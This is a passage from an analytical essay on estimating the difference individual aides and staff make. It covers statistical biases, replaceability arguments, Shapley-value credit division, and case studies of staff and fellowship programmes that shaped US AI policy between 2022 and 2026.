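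A reliable record can also be the work of more than one person. *Leader Value Added* ranks Emílio Médici, who ruled Brazil in the early 1970s, eighth among all the leaders for his contribution to growth. Easterly and Pennings point out that credit for Brazil's boom often goes to his finance minister, Delfim Netto. Their model doesn't separate the effects of ministers or officials from those of the leader, so whatever Netto achieved counts towards Médici's score.

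### When few people change offices

To calculate reliability, researchers need to know how much aides' true effects vary, and the variance of the raw scores is too high an estimate. In the example, the measured scores have a variance of 5, but only 1 of that comes from real differences between aides, so a study that reported the raw variance would exaggerate the true variance fivefold.

In a movers design, the exaggeration is worse when few people change offices, a problem economists call limited mobility bias. Suppose that offices A and B are equally good and that only one official ever moves between them. By luck, she handles three more cases a month after moving to B. The researcher concludes that B adds three cases a month. But B's other officials handle as many cases as A's, so he also concludes that B's officials are three cases a month worse than A's. Both differences come only from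 one official's luck. If 20 officials had moved, their luck would mostly have cancelled out.

One remedy is to group similar offices, so that more moves connect each group to the others. *Gender Differences in Comparative Advantage Matches* (2024) acknowledges that this requires extra assumptions. The main one is that the offices in a group are alike. Grouping can also change the results greatly. In *What is a Labor Market?* (2023), differences between firms accounted for 16% of the variance in workers' earnings, but differences between groups of similar jobs accounted for only 1.2%. Some of that drop may have occurred because grouping hid real differences in pay between firms in the same market.

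Another remedy is to estimate the noise by checking how well a model predicts data left out of it, then subtract that noise. The result depends on how much data researchers leave out. *Leave-out estimation of variance components* (2018) reports a variance of firm effects of 0.0296 when leaving out one year of a worker's history at a time, and 0.0241 when leaving out the whole history. The first figure is probably too high because a worker's good luck in one year can carry over into the next.

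A third remedy is shrinkage. *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023) explains that shrinkage avoids the instability that arises when only one person links an office to the rest, but biases every estimate towards the average.

The choice of remedy made a large difference in the Russian procurement study, even though its officers worked with about five organisations each. Best and colleagues' uncorrected estimates of officers' effects had a standard deviation of 0.788, which would account for 38% of the variance in log prices. Their preferred estimates, which use shrinkage, imply the 4% given earlier. The uncorrected estimates also implied that better officers tended to work for worse organisations, but shrinkage reversed that relationship. The example of offices A and B showed the same pattern of opposite errors as the uncorrected estimates.

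However, when Best and colleagues divided the purchases into two random halves and kept only the differences that appeared in both, the officers' effects looked about as large as they had without correction. The 4% figure may also be too low, because shrunken estimates vary less than the true effects. In the example of the aide whose measured effect is +5, the true effects have a standard deviation of 1, but the shrunken estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.45. The combined effect of an officer and an organisation is more certain, because opposite errors in the two estimates cancel when researchers add them.

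### The aide who becomes famous

Stories about successful aides have the same problem, and usually nobody corrects for it. Suppose 5,000 aides each work on five provisions, and each provision has a 20% chance of passing regardless of who works on it. A given aide has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of seeing all five pass, but there is about an 80% chance that at least one of the 5,000 will. A journalist who writes about such an aide will find plenty of drafts, meetings and grateful colleagues, because she did work on all five.

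Because the journalist chose her for having done well, the relevant question is how likely it was that *anyone* would do so well by luck, not how likely she was to. Berry and Fowler make this point about Bill Belichick, who won six Super Bowls as coach of the New England Patriots. They simulated 10,000 histories of the league in which coaches made no difference. In only five of them did any coach do as well as he had over 17 seasons, so luck is a very poor explanation of his record.

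Short records are much less convincing. The best first season by any coach was Adam Walsh's with the Rams in 1945, but some coach did at least as well in 62% of the simulated histories. Walsh had a mediocre second season and never coached professionally again. No coach's record was clearly better than luck until he had served five seasons. Most House aides leave well before that, and few have results as clear as a win or a loss.

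A researcher can avoid much of this bias by choosing aides before the outcomes are known, or by judging a famous aide only on what she did after becoming famous. Evidence about how a decision was made is also less prone to this bias than a record of success, because a bill can get through committee by luck, but an aide's unusual argument is unlikely to end up in the senator's notes by chance.

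## The replacement hire and the division of credit

Even if a researcher has enough data to estimate one aide's effect reliably, someone deciding whether to take a similar job still needs to know who would get it otherwise. The usual methods don't identify that person. They compare the aide with some other baseline, which depends on the method.

| Method | What it compares the person with |
|---|---|
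| Interviews | Usually an empty post, unless the interviewer asks about a stand-in |
| Process tracing | The same decision without her contribution |
| Comparing documents | Nobody, since it measures only how far texts or positions match |
| Movers design, one official per post | Other officials in linked posts |
| Movers design, teams | The same team without her, or partly with her successor |
| Sudden departure, post left empty | An empty post |
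| Sudden departure, post refilled | Her successor |
| Yearly intakes, such as law clerks | Intakes with different views |
| Shuffled tenures | Other holders of the post, as a group |

For officials who work alone, the movers design comes fairly close to the replacement comparison, but researchers still have to account for who would otherwise have been hired. The design's equation measures only differences between officials. Adding 5% to every official's effect and subtracting 5% from every office's would fit the data equally well, so researchers have to pick a reference point, usually the average official. Suppose a hospital's buyer pays 8% less than the average buyer would. If the hospital's second choice would have paid 6% less than average, hiring her lowers prices by only about 2%. The second choice probably would be better than average, because a hospital that attracts one good buyer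 tends to attract others. If he has never held such a post, the study has no estimate for him.

Published results often come from comparing people who differ more than two finalists for the same job usually do. The 18% fall in Russian procurement prices, for example, came from replacing an officer in the worst quarter with one in the best.

### Who would have had the job

The simplest way to identify the likely replacement is to ask the employer for the shortlist and the scores the panel gave before anyone knew how the appointment would turn out. But the runner-up might have refused the job. *When your top choice turns you down* shows that the usual formulas for the benefits of selection tests ignore refusals, and could overstate those benefits by 30% to 80% in realistic conditions. The most likely replacement may therefore be the third or fourth candidate on the shortlist.

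Researchers could also use job refusals. Some first choices turn a job down for private reasons, such as a spouse's career, and the office then hires its second choice. Comparing these offices with similar ones whose first choice accepted would almost directly estimate the difference between hiring the first choice and hiring the replacement. The estimate would be too high if good candidates mostly refuse offers from badly run offices.

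Predecessors are easier to trace than runners-up. The last four people in a post show what sort of person the office tends to hire, provided the researcher compares them at the same stage, such as their first year. They are a worse guide if the office has since changed hands or raised its pay.

Without information about individuals, a researcher can estimate the gap between the best applicant and the second best from the number of applicants and the spread of their ability. The gap also depends on the shape of the distribution, as 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) points out. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 10 applicants is on average 0.54 standard deviations ahead of the second best, and the best of 100 is 0.36 ahead. If ability instead has a long tail, so that a quarter as many people meet a standard twice as high, the best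 applicant is typically about 40% better than the second best, whether 10 people apply or 1,000.

Employers also can't observe ability directly. If an office's assessments have a correlation of 0.5 with true ability, the expected gap in ability between its first and second choices out of 100 applicants falls from 0.36 to 0.18 standard deviations. In the study of South Korea's export offices, a manager one standard deviation better raised exports by 37%. If applicants varied as much as those managers did, a gap of 0.18 standard deviations would raise exports by only about 6%.

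For policy staff, differences in the finalists' policy goals may matter more than differences in their ability. A trade union lawyer and a former industry lobbyist might draft equally well but disagree about whether a whistleblower law should cover contractors. Such differences are smaller when an office hires only people who share its views.

Ordinary jobs provide better evidence on replacement. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) analysed 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany. On average, the remaining workers' wages rose and they became more likely to stay, with the wage gains concentrated among those in the same occupation. If firms could have hired an equally good outsider immediately, they would have had little reason to pay existing staff more. A 2017 summary of earlier results on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also titled *How Substitutable Are Workers?*,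 adds that long-serving workers and those in specialised occupations were harder to replace from outside. This suggests that a committee's tax counsel is harder to replace than a legislative correspondent. However, the German results probably overstate how hard it is to replace a new hire, because the workers who died had years of experience that a new hire hasn't gained yet.

### MacAskill's argument and the reply

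In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill uses replacement to argue against a common view of ethical careers. He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she refuses, somebody slightly less effective will take the job and save perhaps nine. By taking it, then, she saves only one extra life a week. If she instead takes a highly paid job and donates two-thirds of her salary, she can pay for charity workers whom nobody would otherwise have hired. Whoever would otherwise have had that highly paid job would probably have donated little.

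MacAskill concluded that the second career typically does more good. Besides replacement, he argued that high earners can fund more than one worker, choose the best charity and change their minds later. For his overall estimate, he assumed that half of the charity job's benefits, rather than nine-tenths, would happen without Sophie.

80,000 Hours, the careers organisation he co-founded, later decided that it had sometimes presented replaceability too simply. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised to people it might have discouraged from taking valuable jobs. It argued that the employer may find nobody else suitable, that the first choice may be much better than the second, and that the displaced candidate can do good elsewhere. It also advised applicants to ask what the employer would do if it couldn't hire them.

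Even a modest chance of an empty post matters. In the example of the provision that passes with probability 30% with a particular staffer, 25% with her replacement and 10% with nobody, suppose there is an 80% chance that the office would have found the replacement. Her expected effect is:

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 percentage points.

That is 60% more than the simple replacement comparison gives.

Most employers seem to refill most posts. The appendix to Mercan and Schoefer's *New Jobs and Old Jobs* reports about 0.73 extra new hires at a workplace for each extra worker who quit. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Replacement Hiring Means Job Vacancies Beget More Vacancies*, more than 40% of employers have the same number of staff a year later, and nearly 30% do even four years later. House offices have a particular reason to hire this way, because the limit of 18 full-time staff stops them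 from simply adding another good applicant. But an extra candidate may well increase the number of people hired by an agency that is building a new team and has more openings than qualified applicants.

### Where the displaced candidate goes

The displaced candidate usually takes another job, which somebody else would otherwise have had. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) called this the "Iteration Effect" and criticised the simple comparison with a single replacement because it omits this effect.

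Suppose that Sophie takes the charity job and her would-be replacement, who also saves nine lives a week in his next post, gets a similar job at a second charity. He displaces someone who would have saved seven there. She moves to a third charity and displaces someone who would have saved four, and he leaves charity work. If everyone is equally effective at each charity, the total effect is:

(10 − 9) + (9 − 7) + (7 − 4) = 6 lives a week.

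The middle terms cancel, leaving 10 − 4 = 6 lives. When the jobs are equally valuable, the right comparison is with the person who drops out at the end of the chain, not with the runner-up. In this example, MacAskill's figure of one life is too low by a factor of six.

Real chains are harder to add up because jobs differ in value and the person who drops out may do something useful in another field. If Sophie would otherwise have worked for a fourth charity, taking this job also leaves that post to somebody else and starts another chain. Such chains are common. Mercan and Schoefer (2020) report in *Jobs and Matches* that employers classify 56% of their vacancies as replacements for people who quit, and they argue that the chains can raise total employment.

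In policy work, a displaced candidate may also go on to work against the policy the hired aide supports. If an aide who favours a whistleblower protection bill is hired over a candidate who mainly wanted to work in the Senate, the losing candidate may join an office that opposes the bill. The more able he is, the more his work there reduces the aide's effect.

MacAskill acknowledged in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than in his example, but said this didn't affect the philosophical point. He is right that the complexity doesn't undermine the claim that a worker's direct output can overstate the difference she makes, but it does affect how often the highly paid career is the better choice.

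### Dividing the credit for joint work

Even if researchers knew exactly what would have happened without each member of a team, the members' individual effects might not add up to what the team achieved. The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, is a rule for dividing credit so that the shares do add up. Each person's share is the amount they add when they join the team, averaged over every order in which the members could join.

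Suppose a clause needs a drafter, a negotiator and a committee counsel, and fails without any one of them. Each has a counterfactual effect of 100%, and the sum is 300%. The three can join in six orders. Whoever joins last completes the team and adds 100%, while the other two add nothing. Each person is last in two of the six orders, so each gets:

(2 × 100% + 4 × 0%) ÷ 6 = 33.3%.

Now suppose that two aides each persuade the senator to accept the clause, and either would have been enough. The clause would have passed without the first aide, and also without the second, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero. There are two possible orders, and whoever joins first adds 100%. Each aide's Shapley value is:

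(100% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 50%.

Uncertain cases often fall between these extremes. If persuading the senator is enough to pass the clause, and each aide independently has a 50% chance of persuading him or her, the clause passes 50% of the time when one aide tries and 75% when both do. Each aide therefore adds 25 percentage points to what the other would achieve alone, for a total of 50. Each aide's Shapley value is 37.5 points, for a total of 75.

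### Sempere's case for Shapley values

Nuño Sempere thinks people should also use Shapley values to decide what to do. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. Neither made a counterfactual difference, since the other would have invented it anyway, but the Shapley value gives each half the credit. It also ignores who joined first, so nobody can claim more by waiting until everyone else has committed.

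The rule also gives nothing to a person who never adds anything. This property doesn't follow from the others Sempere lists, though he says it does. Dividing the credit equally among everyone in the building, including people who did no work on the project, would satisfy all the others.

In his most interesting example, twenty people can either work on a joint project worth 100 that needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. Anyone who leaves the joint project gives up 100 to gain 10, so people who look only at their own counterfactual effects may all stay, for a total of 100. The Shapley value of staying is 100 ÷ 20 = 5, which is less than 10, so if everyone follows Shapley values, they all leave and produce a total of 200.

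However, if only one person follows it, the joint project collapses and the total falls to 10. The twenty need to agree to switch together, and they can see that this is worth doing by comparing 200 with 100, without dividing any credit.

### Parfit on what people do together

The philosopher Derek Parfit had already argued against choosing by shares. The first mistake he describes in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is to think that the good each person does equals her share of the total benefit.

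In one of his cases, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four people are ready to do it, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people alone. If she joins, her share is 100 ÷ 5 = 20 lives, which is more than ten, but the miners would have survived without her and the ten would die. In a second case, there are only four rescuers, and all are needed, but one of them could instead save 50 people elsewhere. Her share of the miners is 25, which is less than 50, yet if she leaves, all hundred miners die.

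The Shapley value of joining is also 20 in the first case and 25 in the second, so anyone who simply compared it with the alternative would choose wrongly both times. Parfit's rule is to choose the act that results in people benefiting most. By this rule, each of the four rescuers in the second case saves a hundred lives, and Parfit didn't think it was a problem that these add up to 400.

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that the other rescuers have already decided, so they should count as part of the circumstances. This gives the right answers, but it leaves only one player, and Sempere himself notes that the Shapley value of a single player is just her counterfactual effect. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* defends the Shapley value for situations in which people are cooperating, where it is more plausible because one person's choice can change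 what the others do. But people who are cooperating can still ask what would happen. Those who can talk to one another can compare joint plans directly, and those who can't have to predict how the others will respond.

Parfit had more trouble with cases in which each of several people does enough to cause the result. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither makes a difference, so by Parfit's rule neither harms him. Parfit answered in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, and right because it is one of a set that together help. To exclude bystanders, he counted only the smallest group who could have changed the result if they had all acted differently. By this standard, the two aides who each persuaded the senator won the clause together, though neither won it alone.

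There can be more than one smallest group. When five people stand on the platform and four would be enough, the miners would die if any two of the five stayed away, and there are ten such pairs.

Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what a group does. He distinguished between what would be best given all the facts and what a person ought to do given what she has reason to believe. If neither gunman knew about the other, both acted wrongly in the second sense, because each had reason to think he was killing someone. Similarly, an aide who knows that her colleague has a 50% chance of persuading the senator should value her own attempt at 25 percentage points, even if it turns out that her colleague succeeded.

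Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter?*, finds Parfit's 1984 position inconsistent about whether merely taking part in a successful effort matters morally. *Overdetermination and Obligation* argues that wrongness in these cases depends on people's intentions rather than on what the group causes. Parfit's later view seems the most useful for choosing a job, because an applicant can't know whether her work will be redundant and has to act on probabilities.

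### Choosing work and rewarding it

Much of the disagreement comes from using one number for two purposes. People deciding what to do need a counterfactual estimate of how their choice would change the outcome. But dividing a fixed amount of praise, pay or funding for past work requires a rule whose shares add up to the total.

The same facts can call for both dividing credit and estimating what would change without each contributor. Suppose a chief of staff has a $6,000 bonus for two aides, either of whom would have persuaded the senator alone. Paying each $3,000 is fair because they did equally good work, but next time she should send only one and give the other something else to do. If a foundation funded three groups that were each necessary for a law, it should count one law in its annual report, not three. But if it considers withdrawing one of the grants from a similar campaign, it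 should expect to lose the whole law.

Shapley values have problems even as a way of dividing rewards, because they depend on who counts as a player. In one of Sempere's examples, an organisation has a job that produces 100 units of value, and two equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. The organisation gets 66.7 units of credit and each applicant gets 16.7, including the one it didn't hire. With three applicants, the organisation gets 75 and each applicant gets 8.3. This is a reasonable way to show that applicants are easy to replace when there are many of them, but few people would reward an applicant who wasn't hired. If only the organisation and the person it hired count as players, they get 50 each.

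The division of credit also depends on how people are grouped. Sempere imagines an Indian state that vaccinates people and a charity whose reminders bring in another 500,000. If the state government counts as one player, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000 for the same work. Similarly, credit for a bill depends on whether the committee's staff count as one player or six.

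Calculating Shapley values also requires estimating what every possible combination of people would have produced. An average House office of 13 staff has 8,192 combinations. Kao and Ji's basic equation avoids this problem by assuming that staff effects add up, so an aide's Shapley value equals her estimated effect. But they also found that staff and Representatives reinforce each other's contributions, and it is less obvious who should get credit for the extra output.

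## What is known about individual staff in AI policy

Several people in Washington are reputed to have shaped AI policy, but there is less public evidence about them than about PEPFAR. One reason is that researchers can't request papers from President Biden's White House under freedom of information law until January 2030, five years after he left office. Until then, they have to rely mostly on published rules, press reports and what participants choose to say.

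### The chip export controls of 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US government announced new limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) explains that these limits stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling China their high-end AI chips. Ambrose's *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (2022) calls Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, an architect of the controls. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) credits a wider group, reporting that Biden's staff spent the first two years of his presidency preparing the controls and that he had approved them by early 2022.

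Sullivan passes a hoop test, since he was in his post the whole time. Ambrose's description is only straw-in-the-wind evidence, because a reporter would probably say the same of any national security adviser after a major decision on China. Sullivan said in a September 2022 speech that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips. That fits the claim, but Biden had approved the controls months earlier.

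The main public documents also came too late to help much with who persuaded whom, though they help establish what the government decided. Officials from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the part of the Commerce Department that issued the rule, explained it at a public briefing on 13 October. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge, took questions two weeks later in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022).

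Other officials could claim some of the credit. Jason Matheny oversaw policy on technology and national security at the White House, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). He left in mid-2022 to run RAND, a large research institute, so he was in government when Biden approved the controls but not when the final text came out. The bureau's own regulatory policy team writes its rules. In *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing, and Supercomputer Industries* (2022), the law firm ArentFox Schiff joked that the controls explained why the team had been so hard to reach for two weeks.

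The details these staff settled mattered a great deal. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed well below the rule's limit on how fast chips can exchange data. The limit was 600 gigabytes per second, and the modified chips ran at 300 and 400. The government added those chips to the controlled list in 2023. Whoever chose the original limit affected what Chinese companies could buy for about a year, and may have had more influence than some better-known officials.

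The main rival explanation is that the government was already moving in this direction. Phenomenal World (2025) traces the change to President Trump's first term, when his 2017 security strategy treated China's economic rise as a military threat and Congress banned federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei and ZTE. So different advisers would probably have produced some new controls too. But refusing to buy a company's equipment is a much smaller step than cutting off a whole country's supply of advanced chips, so the trend doesn't explain how far the controls went.

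The AI chip controls have only partly lasted. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) describes the second Trump administration's approach to them as a reversal, which he attributes to fear of China's controls on rare earths.

### The executive order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, oversaw the work, and Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, was one of the main officials involved. In a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan argued that technical understanding influences policy on chips and AI more than lobbying does. He may well be right, though one would expect a technical adviser to hold that view.

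Two outside organisations have claimed some credit. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a White House action due the following week. Stanford HAI's *AI, Ethics, and Public Service* (2023) credits the university's first group of technology policy fellows with helping to develop the order.

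These claims are weak evidence of influence ("straws in the wind") because so little would make them true. RAND's analysis "informed" the order even if its only reader was an official who already agreed with it, and a fellow "helped develop" the order even if they only checked footnotes. To credit RAND with the reporting rule, an investigator would need a RAND paper that proposed the rule before the White House drafted it, and some sign that the drafters used the paper.

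One rival explanation is that the companies had already accepted much of the substance. Three months earlier, in July 2023, seven of them promised the White House they would test their models before release and share information about risks. However, White House staff had negotiated those promises too, so this explanation leaves open the question of who influenced the policy.

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. But the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up just after the order, survived under a new name and with a different mission. An aide who worked on the institute may therefore have had a more lasting effect than one who worked on the reporting rule.

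### The AI Action Plan of 2025

Biographical notes describe Dean Ball, then a White House adviser on AI, as the main staff author of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. His case is unusually easy to study because he wrote a newsletter on AI policy before he took the job. A researcher could measure preference attainment by comparing the plan with his earlier essays, which he can't have adjusted afterwards to match it.

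The claim that the plan exists because of Ball fails a hoop test, because Trump ordered three senior officials in January 2025 to produce one within 180 days, and Ball joined that spring. The claim that he shaped its contents passes, but a close match with his essays wouldn't prove it, because the White House may have hired him for his views. The administration also received more than 10,000 public comments, some of which probably made the same suggestions. The plan consisted largely of recommended actions for federal agencies, so how much of it lasts depends on what each agency does.

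### A licensing proposal

The best-dated document in these cases comes from someone then outside government. On 19 April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed several people a detailed proposal to require companies to get licences for advanced AI. According to Politico, he wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email's contents. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for AI legislation that included licensing.

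The order of events is right, so the claim that Alstott influenced the framework passes a hoop test. But licensing had several other supporters. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recommended it in May at a hearing of the Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. Blumenthal also had a fellow in his office who had come straight from OpenAI, and his spokesperson would not tell Politico whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan. Fellows from another programme, TechCongress, may have contributed to Altman's appearance, since its *Our Impact* lists helping to organise that hearing among their achievements.

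A researcher who has Alstott's paper could compare it with the framework and look for unusual details that appear in both but not in Altman's testimony. Without that comparison, the case for Alstott's influence is weak. Senator Mitt Romney did say that testimony from Alstott and others in September had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". This is good evidence that Alstott reached a senator, but Romney was talking about the dangers of AI rather than licences, and the framework did not become law.

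### Horizon and TechCongress

Much of the public argument over staff influence on AI policy is about fellows, specialists who work in a government office for a year or two while a nonprofit pays them. The two best-known programmes in Washington are Horizon and TechCongress.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It said in a job advertisement that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training and placing another 35 in 2026. Fellows have worked in the Defense, Commerce and State departments, the White House, RAND and the Heritage Foundation. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

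In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained how fellows find hosts. They train part-time for about ten weeks, then talk to possible hosts until both sides find a match. At the time, most fellows earned $105,000 a year, and junior fellows earned $70,000.

Horizon began as a project of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grantmaker is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy provided nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner.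 Horizon has other donors, but this gift was more than four times the $2.66 million it spent in its first year as an independent organisation.

TechCongress is older and works only with Congress. Khan (2026) reports in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that the program has placed nearly 140 technologists since 2015. TechCongress (2026) says it places equal numbers in Democratic and Republican offices, after interviews in February and March. It started with a small crowdfunding campaign and later received $2.5 million from the Knight Foundation. In *TechCongress* (2023), Siegel Family Endowment describes the program as nonpartisan and says it takes no positions on issues.

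Both programmes want fellows to stay in government. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 former fellows, roughly a quarter of those the programme had placed, had become congressional staff by the end of 2025. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had finished Horizon's programme by then had stayed in policy or public service. But Horizon's figure includes jobs at think tanks and agencies, while the TechCongress figure covers only Congress. Zwetsloot says that Horizon has to select people willing to work for government salaries in the long run, and many of them might have entered policy without a fellowship.

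Offices have few other sources of AI expertise. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found that in October 2026 no House member appeared to employ a personal aide who worked only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran was about to hire what was apparently the first. Other members' aides cover AI along with several other subjects and get most of their technical information from committee staff. Comparing a staffer with a vacant post is therefore more realistic for a fellow than for an ordinary aide, because an office that can't get a free AI specialist may well go without one. But if a particular person doesn't apply for a fellowship, the place usually goes to another fellow.

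### What journalists inferred from placements

In October 2023, Politico reported that the three senators leading on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. It also reported that other fellows worked in Senator Blumenthal's office, on two important committees and in three federal departments. Politico described the fellows as already involved in negotiations over how Congress would regulate AI. Its evidence included photographs of two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI and a statement on Open Philanthropy's website that fellows would help draft legislation.

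A few days later, Lazzaro (2023) summarised the investigation for *Fortune* and made the claim more strongly, writing that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy".

The host offices described much smaller roles. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had limited involvement in AI policy. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds semiconductor manufacturing and research. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions and senior aides always supervised the fellow. These statements aren't strong evidence either, since an office would probably say its senator was in charge whether or not the fellow had written the bill.

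The Washington Examiner later made a similar inference about chips. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would have given American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had worked on it. The Senate added the proposal to its annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version.

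The paper had better evidence about two other fellows, because Horizon's own profiles describe their work. One supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both received offers to stay in government. The profiles show that the fellows worked on export controls, but not that their work changed any control.

A placement is evidence of access, which is only the second of the five steps in Christensen's version of process tracing. It is not evidence of access to the principal, since a fellow may spend the year reporting to a legislative assistant. A placement also does not help distinguish influential fellows from the rest, because Horizon says that it places all its fellows. If a researcher thinks that 20% of Horizon fellows change at least one provision of a bill or rule, the researcher should still put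 a particular fellow's chance of doing so at 20% after learning that the fellow has a placement.

Selection further weakens the inference, because an office already writing a bill on chips has a good reason to want a fellow who understands them. The offices that attended the event where TechCongress introduced its 2026 fellows to possible hosts included some working on export controls. If one of them hosts a fellow in March and introduces a chip bill in August, it may have chosen the fellow because it was already planning the bill.

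### The conflict-of-interest dispute

The critics' main complaint doesn't depend on showing that any fellow changed a policy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, another leading AI company. Stretton described the arrangement as the AI industry putting its staff into Congress and called it a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

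Other critics were more worried about what the fellows might believe. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Open Philanthropy's network would shift attention from present harms, such as bias, to speculative ones, and that licensing would entrench the largest companies.

Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said that the Horizon Institute for Public Service doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks or send them to particular offices, and that fellows disagree about these risks. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. Horizon wrote in its advertisement for applicants, *2026 Horizon Fellowship* (2025), that the host organisation supervises and directs the fellow's work. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson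 said that rules aimed at the most advanced models would mostly burden the large companies, the opposite of what Raji expected.

The evidence on screening is mixed. An Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022 said that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that they needn't hold any particular worldview. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism and export controls, and a few have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

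Horizon's reply is mostly about its intentions, and a programme with no policy goals can still change policy. If people who worry about catastrophic risks are more likely to apply, offices will hear more about those risks, even if Horizon never tells a fellow what to say. Neither side has shown whether this happens. It would help to compare the fellows' views with those of the people the same offices might otherwise have taken on.

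### The published evaluations

*TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr, 2018) is the most detailed published evaluation of either programme. Shorr interviewed ten current and former TechCongress fellows and seven of their supervisors (four Democrats and three Republicans). FedScoop's *Tech fellows provide value for members of Congress* reports that the Ford Foundation paid for the evaluation. Shorr had no comparison group, and he says that, unlike a normal evaluation, the project did not focus on judging performance or looking for weaknesses.

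He asked the fellows which tools they had used to influence policy.

| Tool | Fellows who used it (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Letters to agencies or companies | 7 |
| Preparing hearings | 6 |
| Meetings in the office | 5 |
| Roundtables | 3 |
| Internal memos or reports | 3 |
| Bills | 2 |
| Amendments | 1 |

If this is typical, a journalist who assumes that a fellow wrote the host's bill will usually be wrong. But ten people are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of fellows who work on bills could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Also, five of the ten were still partway through their fellowships, so some may have worked on bills later.

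Public records would not show some of what the fellows did. One phoned other offices that were planning technology measures the fellow thought were misguided, and sometimes persuaded them to drop the plans. Several were useful in meetings with lobbyists because they could tell when a technical claim was nonsense. Another noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required.

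The interviews also support the point about selection. Seven of the ten decisions to host a fellow were based on the member's committee assignments, so most of the offices had a reason to work on technology before the fellow arrived.

The supervisors were enthusiastic. One said the fellow "just made us so much faster", which is a vacancy comparison. A few compared fellows from different programmes, which is a little closer to a replacement comparison. One thought the TechCongress fellows were better than some health policy fellows, who tended to watch, and another preferred them to science fellows, who had trouble getting away from their research specialties. But one of the most experienced fellows attributed their own success more to being an activist than to being a technologist. If that is right, an office might have gained as much from a good campaigner with no engineering background.

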